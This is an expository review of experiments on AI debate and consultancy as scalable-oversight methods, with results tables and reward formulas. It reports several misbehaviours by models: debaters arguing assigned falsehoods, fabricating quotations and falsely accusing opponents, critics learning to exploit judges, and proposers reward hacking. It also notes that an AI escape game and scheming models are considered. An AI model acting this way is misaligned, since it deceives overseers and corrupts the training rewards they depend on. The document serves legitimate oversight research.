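
Debate is now 12 points worse than a single expert. The judge also contributes little, since accepting whatever the expert said would score 85%.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Most of these comparisons come from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. The paper used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million calls to language models. Every question had two possible answers, usually the correct one and a randomly chosen wrong one.

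| Type | Tasks | What the judge could not see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ, on Wikipedia articles; a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions | The story, the article or an expert's explanation of the answer |
| Closed | MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school maths), PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods), ordinary GPQA | Nothing |
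| Multimodal | MMMU, college-level questions with images | Nothing |

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. It also served as a judge, as did three weaker models, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Debates had three rounds of simultaneous turns of up to 150 words, and Gemini picked the most persuasive of four drafts for each turn. The judge could ask questions in consultancy but not in debate, because Khan and colleagues had found that questions didn't help.

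When the text was hidden from the judges, they did better with debate than with consultancy, and all except Gemma 7B did better with debate than with no help. All four judges, including the weakest, did best when they could read the text directly.

On the closed tasks debate again beat consultancy, but the comparison with a naive judge was much less favourable:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone.
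- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (*p* = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to make much use of the transcripts, and that the Gemini 1.5 Pro results are of little use for studying supervision because that judge was as capable as the debaters. They rely on the two judges of intermediate strength, whose results suggest that debate has a small benefit or none. Only one of the four tests gave a positive result, which is another reason to treat it as weak evidence.

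On the questions with images, debate and the naive judge did not differ significantly. Consultancy was significantly worse than both according to the main text, but according to an appendix, its difference from debate was not significant.

Most changes to the procedure made little difference. One round worked about as well as three, and simultaneous turns about as well as sequential ones, although Kenton told Quanta Magazine that model judges are influenced by who had the last word. Picking the best of four drafts did not make judges noticeably more accurate, which is mildly discouraging because experimenters use this selection as a stand-in for training. More persuasive debater models led to slightly more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

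The team also read 24 debates on closed tasks that its strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In 6 of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguity in the question. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges need training in judging debates, because language models get far more practice at answering questions.

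### When the expert chooses the side

Kenton and colleagues then used their existing sessions to study experts that defended the answer they preferred. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and kept the consultancies in which its assigned side matched its own answer. In debates, they called the debater defending the model's own answer the *protagonist*. That answer was correct on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of questions with images.

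Judges accepted the consultant's chosen answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate than with a consultant when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong. The opponent therefore served its purpose of helping the judge catch the stronger model's mistakes.

Open consultancy had higher overall accuracy than debate on the extractive tasks, and also on the other tasks when the judge was weak. With the strongest judge, the two were roughly equal on those other tasks. The expert in open consultancy was usually right, so a judge who believed it was usually right too. Open debate could not benefit in the same way because it used the same transcripts as ordinary debate with a label added, so its overall accuracy was bound to be nearly the same. Kenton and colleagues suggest a fairer test in which both debaters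 choose their answers freely and may agree.

Which protocol is better depends on how harmful an undetected mistake would be. Training a model on verdicts from open consultancy would tend to reinforce the model's errors, even if those verdicts were right more often.

### Is consultancy a fair stand-in for ordinary human feedback?

Like Michael and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues treat assigned consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. They concede that it is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

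There are good reasons for the coin toss. It stops a judge from scoring well by deferring to the consultant. It also produces as many dishonest sessions as honest ones, which matters if lies are rare but dangerous. And an AI system that wanted to mislead people would not choose at random when to lie, so its accuracy on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to how well a judge would catch it.

The objection to using consultancy as a baseline is that nobody trains an assistant by ordering it to argue for falsehoods half the time, so debate might beat consultancy and still lose to the method it is supposed to replace. Results from the dishonest half are also hard to interpret if honesty training has made the consultant bad at lying, as may have happened with GPT-4 in 2023.

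In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argued that letting an untrusted AI choose which side to argue can work even if the AI is scheming, provided developers train it to produce answers and justifications that are as convincing as possible. If the best argument for the truth is more convincing than the best argument for a falsehood, a consultant that cares only about convincing the judge will pick the truth. After training, the supervisor can simply accept its answers.

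Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 QuALITY experiments, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and the protocol. In the 2023 consultancy about the Soviet spy, for example, the false answer looked good until a debater quoted the planted invoice. A consultant might therefore choose a falsehood that would fail against an opponent. Roger's reasoning works only if the truth is already more convincing without an opponent.

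In the Alignment Forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Roger pointed out that the 2024 results don't show what a consultant would do after being trained to be as convincing as possible. The consultants in Kenton and colleagues' experiments defended whatever the model would have answered anyway.

The single-expert arrangement is realistic in that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Its 50% rate of wrong answers is unrealistic, but experimenters can deal with that fairly easily by reporting honest and dishonest consultancies separately, so that readers can apply whatever error rate they think is plausible. With the invented figures above, debate beats consultancy only if the expert is right less than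 65% of the time.

This correction still overestimates how accurate judges are under consultancy. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when a consultant had chosen the wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it, probably because models make their own mistakes on harder questions. Assigned wrong answers can also fall on easy questions, where judges catch them more easily.

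### Debate against two experts who cooperate

Experimenters don't need to assign sides if the experts already disagree. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two strong models the same multiple-choice questions and kept 620 disagreements in which exactly one model was right. The questions came from the expert-level tests GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

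In the debate condition, each expert had to defend its first answer for the whole exchange. In *disagreement resolution*, the experts tried to find the truth together. On each turn they identified a *crux*, the premise or step their disagreement depended on, and then either kept their answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed, or after five turns. In double consultancy, each expert wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's arguments.

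This table gives average judge accuracy. The last row shows what a judge would have scored by always accepting the better expert's original answer.

| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive judge | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
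| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Judges scored almost 30 points higher with debate than the naive judge did, but they had only two answers to choose from, one of them correct, while the naive judge had the full list of options. Random guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the arguments themselves added nothing on average.

Average accuracy was about 8 points lower in debate, where the experts answer each other, than in double consultancy, and debate did worse in 8 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and test. Jiang and colleagues write that both interactive methods, debate and disagreement resolution, generally beat double consultancy. Their figures support this for disagreement resolution, which won in 9 of the 12 combinations, but not for debate.

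Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in 8 of them the difference was statistically significant. It did so largely by taking the decision away from the judge. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy is therefore roughly

P(both experts settle on the truth) + P(they still disagree) × *q*

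where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a remaining disagreement. With so few disagreements left, the second term is tiny.

The experts sometimes agreed without good reason. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves, and in 36% it went from right to wrong. If both experts agree on a wrong answer, the judge has almost no chance of noticing.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably, which makes cooperation a sensible way to use them. Debate is meant for experts who may not be honest, and this experiment doesn't test that case. It does show that weak judges can find an argument between strong models less useful than two separate essays. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points when Jiang and colleagues gave the GPT-4o and Claude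 transcripts to stronger judges.

### Four ways to make the judge less able

The easiest way to keep a judge less informed is to hide a text from them. The experimenter controls what the judge is missing, and the missing facts usually decide the question. Khan and colleagues recommended this design for models up to GPT-4, which did not yet reason well enough to create a useful gap between debater and judge on their own. But a judge can succeed just by getting the right quotes. In their survey, 81% of human judges said they mostly relied on quotes. This design doesn't test whether a judge can follow reasoning beyond their own ability. It also depends on a tool that guarantees the quotes are real, and Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising much stronger systems would have one.

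Using a weaker model as the judge creates a gap in both reasoning and knowledge. This is closer to the long-term problem, but the gap is hard to control. The judge may be too weak to use any argument, like Gemma 7B, or strong enough to answer alone. Both Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models rate text from their own family higher. Because weak models have quirks like this, success with one doesn't show that people would judge the same way.

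Kenton and colleagues propose that future experiments could also give the debaters tools that the judge lacks, such as the ability to run code. If a debater reports a program's output and the judge can't run the program, the output is much like a passage from a hidden text, except that nobody has verified it. Such an experiment would test how judges handle claims they can't check, rather than whether they can understand a difficult argument, because the judges might reason just as well as the debaters.

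The newest method is to limit the judge's thinking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and kept its visible reply under fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The paper compared debates with one turn (Alice), two turns (Alice, Bob) and three turns (Alice, Bob, Alice). The extra turns helped more when the judge was weaker. But Bob also easily swayed the weakened judge, and he routinely made up quotations or falsely accused Alice of misreading the question instead of criticising her maths.

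Limiting a judge's reasoning doesn't change what the judge knows, so it doesn't test the effect of gaps in knowledge. It also doesn't always weaken the judge. When Kenton and colleagues let their older judge models reason before answering, the judges did no better and sometimes did worse. Experimenters who use this method have to check that it made the judge less able.

### Measuring the gap by general capability

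A statement such as "the judge was weaker" doesn't say by how much. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap with Elo ratings, which come from chess. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and calculated separate ratings for its skill as a judge and as a debater. If a judge has rating *J* and a debater *D*, the judge's expected chance of reaching the right verdict is

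*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a judge rated 400 points higher should be right about 91% of the time.

One experiment used three-round debates with 13 models and 20 questions from each of four tests: TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. Judges could not see the source texts. On every test except BoolQ, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at defeating a judge. Their lack of advantage at defeating judges is unsurprising, since a stronger debater is better at both lying and exposing lies.

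Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests a model specialised in judging might hold up against very persuasive debaters. But the rise in judges' ratings doesn't show that debate helped them, because a more capable model would also answer more TruthfulQA questions correctly without a debate.

They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the supervised model is 400 points above the first overseer. The overseer can work in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one and that model then checks the next. They made the same estimate for three other games:

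| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers look for a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is almost four times that of the next best method, but the comparison favours debate. Someone who judged a single debate by tossing a coin would be right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. Engels and colleagues point this out, and expect debate's rate to settle near 50% as the gap grows.

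The estimate also extrapolates beyond the data. The debate models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap tested was 274 points.

### When a critic knows more than the judge

A general rating may be the wrong measure. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate helped when one skill differed, the ability to tell whether a proposed answer is correct.

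Both sides choose their positions. One model, the *proposer*, solves a problem. A second, the *critic*, says whether it agrees, and both then argue in two simultaneous rounds. The judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

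They scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers. For each class, F1 combines the share of the judge's labels for that class that were right with the share of answers in that class that the judge found. If 75% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 43%, because it finds none of the incorrect ones.

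| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
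| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since it was 13 points for the last pair, which gained nothing, and under 9 points for the first pair, which gained a lot.

According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic must be better at labelling solutions than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two. The critic was slightly worse than the judge with gpt-oss, and only 0.7 points better with the smallest judge. These judges also did less of their own work when a critic was present. In debates, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 31% of the verdicts it got right, compared with 82% in consultancy.

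With only five pairs, and with both conditions failing in the same pairs, the data can't show which condition matters more. The researchers acknowledge that the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The explanation is plausible, but it still needs to be tested by predicting the result for a new pair.

One follow-up shows how much a reported benefit can depend on the baseline. Elasky and colleagues reused the programming transcripts of the largest Qwen debaters and changed only the judge or its instructions. The original instructions told the judge, among other things, to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. The simpler instructions left this out.

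| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2% | 83.3% | 14 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4% | 84.7% | 7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5% | 83.7% | 3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0% | 83.9% | 2 points |

Debate's apparent benefit over consultancy falls from 14 points to 2, although debate scores barely change. About half of the original benefit came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at judging consultancy. Most of the rest disappears when the judge is as capable as the debaters.

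A second consultant did not provide the same benefit as the critic. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, two consultants independently solved each problem and defended their own answers, so they could agree, unlike in the usual double consultancy. Compared with using one consultant, this changed macro-F1 by an insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

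The exchange between the two sides mattered very little here too. In the three successful pairs, judges who read only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. Their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a supervisor who accepted the critic's opinion would have done about as well. Accepting it is good enough when the critic is honest, but nobody had trained these critics to win, so the experiment can't show whether the judges would have resisted a deceptive one.

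## Judges' verdicts as training rewards for debaters

Most of the model debaters described so far were prompted to debate, sometimes with a second model picking the best of several drafts. But debate is meant as a training method. As debaters adapt to a judge, the judge's accuracy could rise because honest debaters learn to find better evidence, or fall because dishonest ones learn what the judge tends to believe.

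### Turning a verdict into a reward

In self-play, one model plays both debaters and learns from both. With two fixed answers, a training step goes roughly like this:

1. One copy of the model gets a question and an answer to defend, and another copy gets the opposite answer.
2. Both copies write their arguments.
3. The judge reads the transcript and gives a credence in each answer.
4. A program converts these credences into a reward for each copy.
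5. The training algorithm makes arguments that earned a high reward more likely and arguments that earned a low one less likely.
6. The updated model plays both sides of the next question.

None of these steps uses the answer key, so in principle the same loop could run on questions that nobody can answer.

In step 4, if *p* is the judge's credence in a debater's own answer, the debater's reward can be *p*, its logarithm, or the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The table gives the rewards of the winner and the loser.

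| Reward | Judge 80% sure | Judge 99% sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
| Logarithm | −0.22 and −1.61 | −0.01 and −4.61 |
| Log-odds | 1.39 and −1.39 | 4.60 and −4.60 |

A winner who raises the judge's credence from 80% to 99% gains 0.19 under the plain credence rule and 3.2 under the log-odds rule, so log-odds put far more weight on making the judge extremely sure. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers at New York University tried all three rules. Plain credence produced the strongest debaters by a small margin, as models trained with the other two rules won 41 to 42% of their debates against models trained with it.

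The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* used the judge's log-odds as the debater's reward. Training made the debater more persuasive, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Later versions of the judge were more accurate, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers. The rise in accuracy therefore shows that a judge can learn to judge debates better, but not that training debaters helps.

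### Debaters trained on hidden stories

NYU's Alignment Research Group tested this by keeping the judge fixed. In a first progress update, the group described debates with one speech per side, about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. It made 16 debaters of different strength by combining four models with four amounts of draft selection. Without further training, the open models argued like high-school debaters, with greetings such as "Good morning, judge", so the group first trained them on transcripts of earlier debates.

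Judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the same trend appeared when the judge heard from two consultants who had never faced an opponent. Stronger models may present better evidence with or without a debate, so the trend was not evidence for debate in particular.

The later self-play paper used two rounds of simultaneous turns. The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before training, the judge sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was wrong half the time. The researchers therefore trained it on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael et al. and Khan et al., which made it more accurate and better calibrated. Calibration matters more here than in an ordinary experiment because the judge's credence is also the debaters' reward.

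For each practice debate, the debater in training wrote two alternative openings, then two alternative second speeches after each. This produced four debates, and the judge gave a verdict on each one. The reward for an opening was the average of the two verdicts that followed it. If the judge's credences were 70% and 50% after one opening and 40% and 20% after the other, the openings earned 0.6 and 0.3.

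The researchers then turned each pair of rewards, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into a target probability of preferring the first speech:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

In the example, this is 89%. The usual version of the method, direct preference optimization, records only which speech was better, so it treats narrow and decisive wins the same. The researchers' version kept the size of the difference and limited how far the model could drift from its starting point. The team trained consultants in the same way, except that the judge read only one side.

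| | Debaters | Consultants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate before training | 31% | 36% |
| Win rate after training | 67% | 50% |
| Change in judge accuracy | +4 points | None detectable |
| Change in the amount quoted | +96% | −70% |
| Correlation between win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o judge | 0.98 | 0.51 |

Debaters' and consultants' win rates can't be compared directly, because a debater's win rate comes from debates against other versions of the debater, while a consultant's is how often the judge sided with it. The gain in judge accuracy was statistically significant (*p* < 10⁻⁶) on a test set of 433 questions.

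The last two rows help explain why only debate training made the judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted more of the story, and their improvement carried over to a judge that wasn't used in their training. Consultants quoted less, though that change was barely significant, and they seem to have learned habits that worked mainly on their own judge. An opponent probably makes such habits less effective, since an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one.

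The benefit was still small. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, where the experts had trained without an opponent. The result is good evidence that training debaters need not ruin a fixed judge's accuracy. But the judge was a far more capable model than the debaters, so the result is little evidence of what would happen with a judge who reasons less well than they do.

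### When the model chooses its own answer

A model that trains on assigned sides gets better at defending both true and false answers, but it doesn't learn which to give. To learn that, the model has to choose its own answer, and the reward has to depend on the choice.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested a possible reward without training any models. Its judge labelled a single proposed solution as right or wrong, and that label could serve as the proposer's reward. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, adding a critic led the judge to accept 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while the share of right solutions it rejected hardly changed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added maths problems and described success as requiring a minimum level of capability in the judge.

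They consider accepting a wrong solution the worse mistake, because it teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But the two mistakes may do equal harm. Suppose the judge accepts a share *a* of right solutions and a share *b* of wrong ones, and an accepted solution earns 1. The proposer then gains *a* − *b* on average by being right, and this gain is what matters in training that compares several solutions to the same problem. Lowering *a* by ten points reduces the gain exactly as much as raising *b* by ten points.

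Judge accuracy can be a poor guide to this gain because it also depends on how often the proposer is right already. If that share is *s*, accuracy is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)

Here are three invented judges of a proposer who is right 90% of the time:

| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge accuracy | Gain from being right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 98% | 90% | 89% | 0.08 |
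| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.60 |
| Harsh | 30% | 10% | 36% | 0.20 |

The lenient judge is the most accurate because it accepts nearly everything from a proposer who is nearly always right, but it gives the proposer the least incentive to be right. If the proposer found a kind of wrong solution that this judge accepts 99% of the time, training would start to favour wrong solutions over right ones. The harsh judge is wrong about most solutions, but being right increases the proposer's reward by more than twice as much as it does with the lenient judge.

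### Measuring whether honesty pays

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose to measure this incentive directly. Run the protocol once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Let *p*₁ be the judge's credence in the true answer in the first run, and *p*₀ the credence in the false answer in the second. The *agent score difference* is

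ASD = ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₀

If the judge gives a truthful model 80% and a lying one 60%, the difference between the natural logs of those scores is about 0.29. The difference is positive when the truthful model scores higher and negative when the lying one does.

In their example of a useless protocol, the model picks its answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate. But *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 1, so the agent score difference is zero. The judge's accuracy comes only from the model's existing honesty, which the protocol would do nothing to preserve.

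The same paper has a formula for how a model might respond to the incentive. It chooses the honest answer with probability

*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−ASD/*β*))

where a larger *β* means that the model responds less to rewards. Treating the invented judges' acceptance rates as credences, the lenient judge's score difference is 0.09 and the balanced judge's is 1.39. With *β* = 1, a model would be honest 52% of the time with the lenient judge and 80% of the time with the balanced one. The formula is only a convenient assumption about behaviour, but it shows why a small positive difference offers little protection.

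In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge's accuracy is closely linked to the debaters' incentive to be honest. The judge reads the same two cases whichever debater is called the agent, so *p*₀ = 1 − *p*₁, and a more confident correct verdict always means a bigger reward for honesty. Consultancy has no such link, because the judge reads different transcripts in the two runs and may believe both.

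Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 models as the experts. Some of the Claude experts could use a calculator. For this test, the researchers replaced the measure's logarithms with squared errors, which avoids infinite scores and gives a range from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
| --- | --- |
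| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A single argument for one side, without questions | 1.23 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but its lead over consultancy was larger than its lead over the judge alone. For simultaneous debate and for the judge alone, the squared-error score equals 4*p* − 2, where *p* is the judge's average credence in the true answer, so the scores correspond to average credences of about 85% with debate and 81% without help. With only 100 questions and one judge, this difference is too small to rely on.

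Consultancy's low score is more striking. Letting the judge question the expert made lying more rewarding than it was with a single uninterrupted argument. The opposite happened when people questioned GPT-4 in 2023. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini's questions were poor, or it agreed too readily with whoever it was talking to.

This measure shares a weakness with every experiment on untrained debaters. The models lied because the researchers told them to, and a model trained to win might find lies that get higher rewards. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying is highly rewarded. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since one successful lie by a very capable system could be catastrophic.

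### Debate training on maths problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes how a Google DeepMind team trained a model that chooses its own answers. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's ratings serve as rewards for another. *Reward hacking* occurs when the model in training gets higher rewards by exploiting errors in the ratings, without getting better at the task.

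The proposer solved a competition maths problem, the critic wrote a short critique, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes accepted it, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both roles. The judge, a smaller Gemini model that could solve about 67% of the test problems itself, stayed the same throughout. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. The team also trained a model on the answer key to see how much improvement was possible.

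| Reward | Peak accuracy of the solutions |
| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key, though that is only two percentage points. It made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This helps developers who have no answer key, because they can't tell when to stop training.

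The team measured the judge's performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. If *v* is the share of all solutions the judge accepts, and the other letters mean the same as before, the coefficient can be written as

MCC = (*a* − *b*) √(*s*(1 − *s*) / (*v*(1 − *v*)))

The coefficient is zero when right and wrong solutions do equally well. It is 0.15 for the hypothetical lenient judge and 0.41 for the hypothetical balanced one, even though the lenient judge is more accurate. In the DeepMind baseline, the coefficient fell steadily during training, so reward became less closely tied to correctness. With debate, it held up for much longer.

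Debate may have held up longer partly because the proposer learned more slowly. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer therefore had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge in a given number of steps. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so the comparison can't separate this effect from the critic's. A baseline with the same slow learning rate would help distinguish the two.

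The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers. It stopped following this instruction during training, and its peak accuracy was about the same as without the instruction. This is direct evidence that correct answers earned higher rewards than wrong ones for at least part of the training. But the baseline proposer also abandoned the instruction, so the critic wasn't needed for this. The team calls it a fairly mild test, because a prompt is easier to override than a habit learned in training.

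The critic was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the rejection was correct. Honestly conceding that a solution was correct therefore earned it close to nothing. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It behaved the same way when the prompt was changed to request the strongest case against the solution.

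Critics learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. The team thinks debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems, which used a Qwen3 model as the debater. There too the proposer's solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. These findings are compatible because, as the invented harsh judge shows, a judge can reject most right solutions and still reject wrong ones more often, so the proposer keeps learning. Developers who want only the trained proposer's solutions might accept this exploitation, but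 anyone who relies on the judge's verdicts or on the critic being truthful could not.

A further test suggests that the critic's knowledge was not the main obstacle. The DeepMind team's critic learned to label solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for correct labels, but it progressed slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct label. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. In debate training, the judge can therefore limit what a critic learns even when the critic can recognise the correct label.

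### Whether the critic has to be trained

Training both a proposer and a critic takes more compute than training only a proposer, so it matters whether an untrained critic is good enough. In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this by selecting among drafts, which approximates training with less compute. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pairing. The researchers could then simulate a well-trained proposer by favouring solutions that did well with the judge, and a well-trained critic by favouring critiques that lowered the judge's opinion of the solution, without generating any new text.

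The strength of the selection depends on how many drafts a player may choose from. If a player draws *n* drafts at random from a pool of *N*, with replacement, and keeps the best, the chance of ending up with the draft ranked *r*, counting from the worst, is

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 drafts and *n* = 10, the best draft comes up 18% of the time, compared with 2% when the player takes one at random.

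Programming solutions selected by the judge's opinion alone won more often but were correct less often, a small-scale version of reward hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting for more damaging critiques gave no measurable further benefit on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy on the programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. The main results come from only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment says its method could miss a small benefit from a better critic.

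The DeepMind team concluded the opposite. In its preliminary experiments, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and the team called training both players together essential. The team gives few details of these experiments, so they are not strong evidence either.

Both results could be right if a fixed critic works only until the proposer learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's method only chooses among drafts from an untrained model and treats each problem separately, so unlike real training, it can't find a trick that works on every problem. In the DeepMind experiments, rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key did, probably because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. A proposer trained for long enough against a fixed critic might similarly find the critic's weaknesses.

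## Judges' prior beliefs, confidence and panels of judges

Debaters in training learn what their judge tends to believe, so the judge's prior beliefs matter. Experiments on short stories reveal little about the effect of these beliefs, because hardly anyone has an opinion about a story they haven't read. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges began by giving each answer close to a 50% chance. It is easy to see what neutral judges learn from a debate, but experiments with them can't show how well debate works when the judge already believes the false answer, which is the case Irving and Askell worried about.

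*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists people's priors, limited attention and cognitive biases as sources of systematic error in the judgments used to train AI systems.

To study this, researchers ask judges for an answer, show them a debate and ask again. If *n* judges take part, accuracy changes by

(judges who went from wrong to right − judges who went from right to wrong) / *n*

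The two counts are worth reporting separately, because a format that corrects many judges and misleads just as many would show no change.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true, for instance about how well cloth masks work. Experts had checked all 121 claims against scientific articles. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite sources, and the judge could question them. Consultancy used a single copy. Each format had 448 sessions.

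| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

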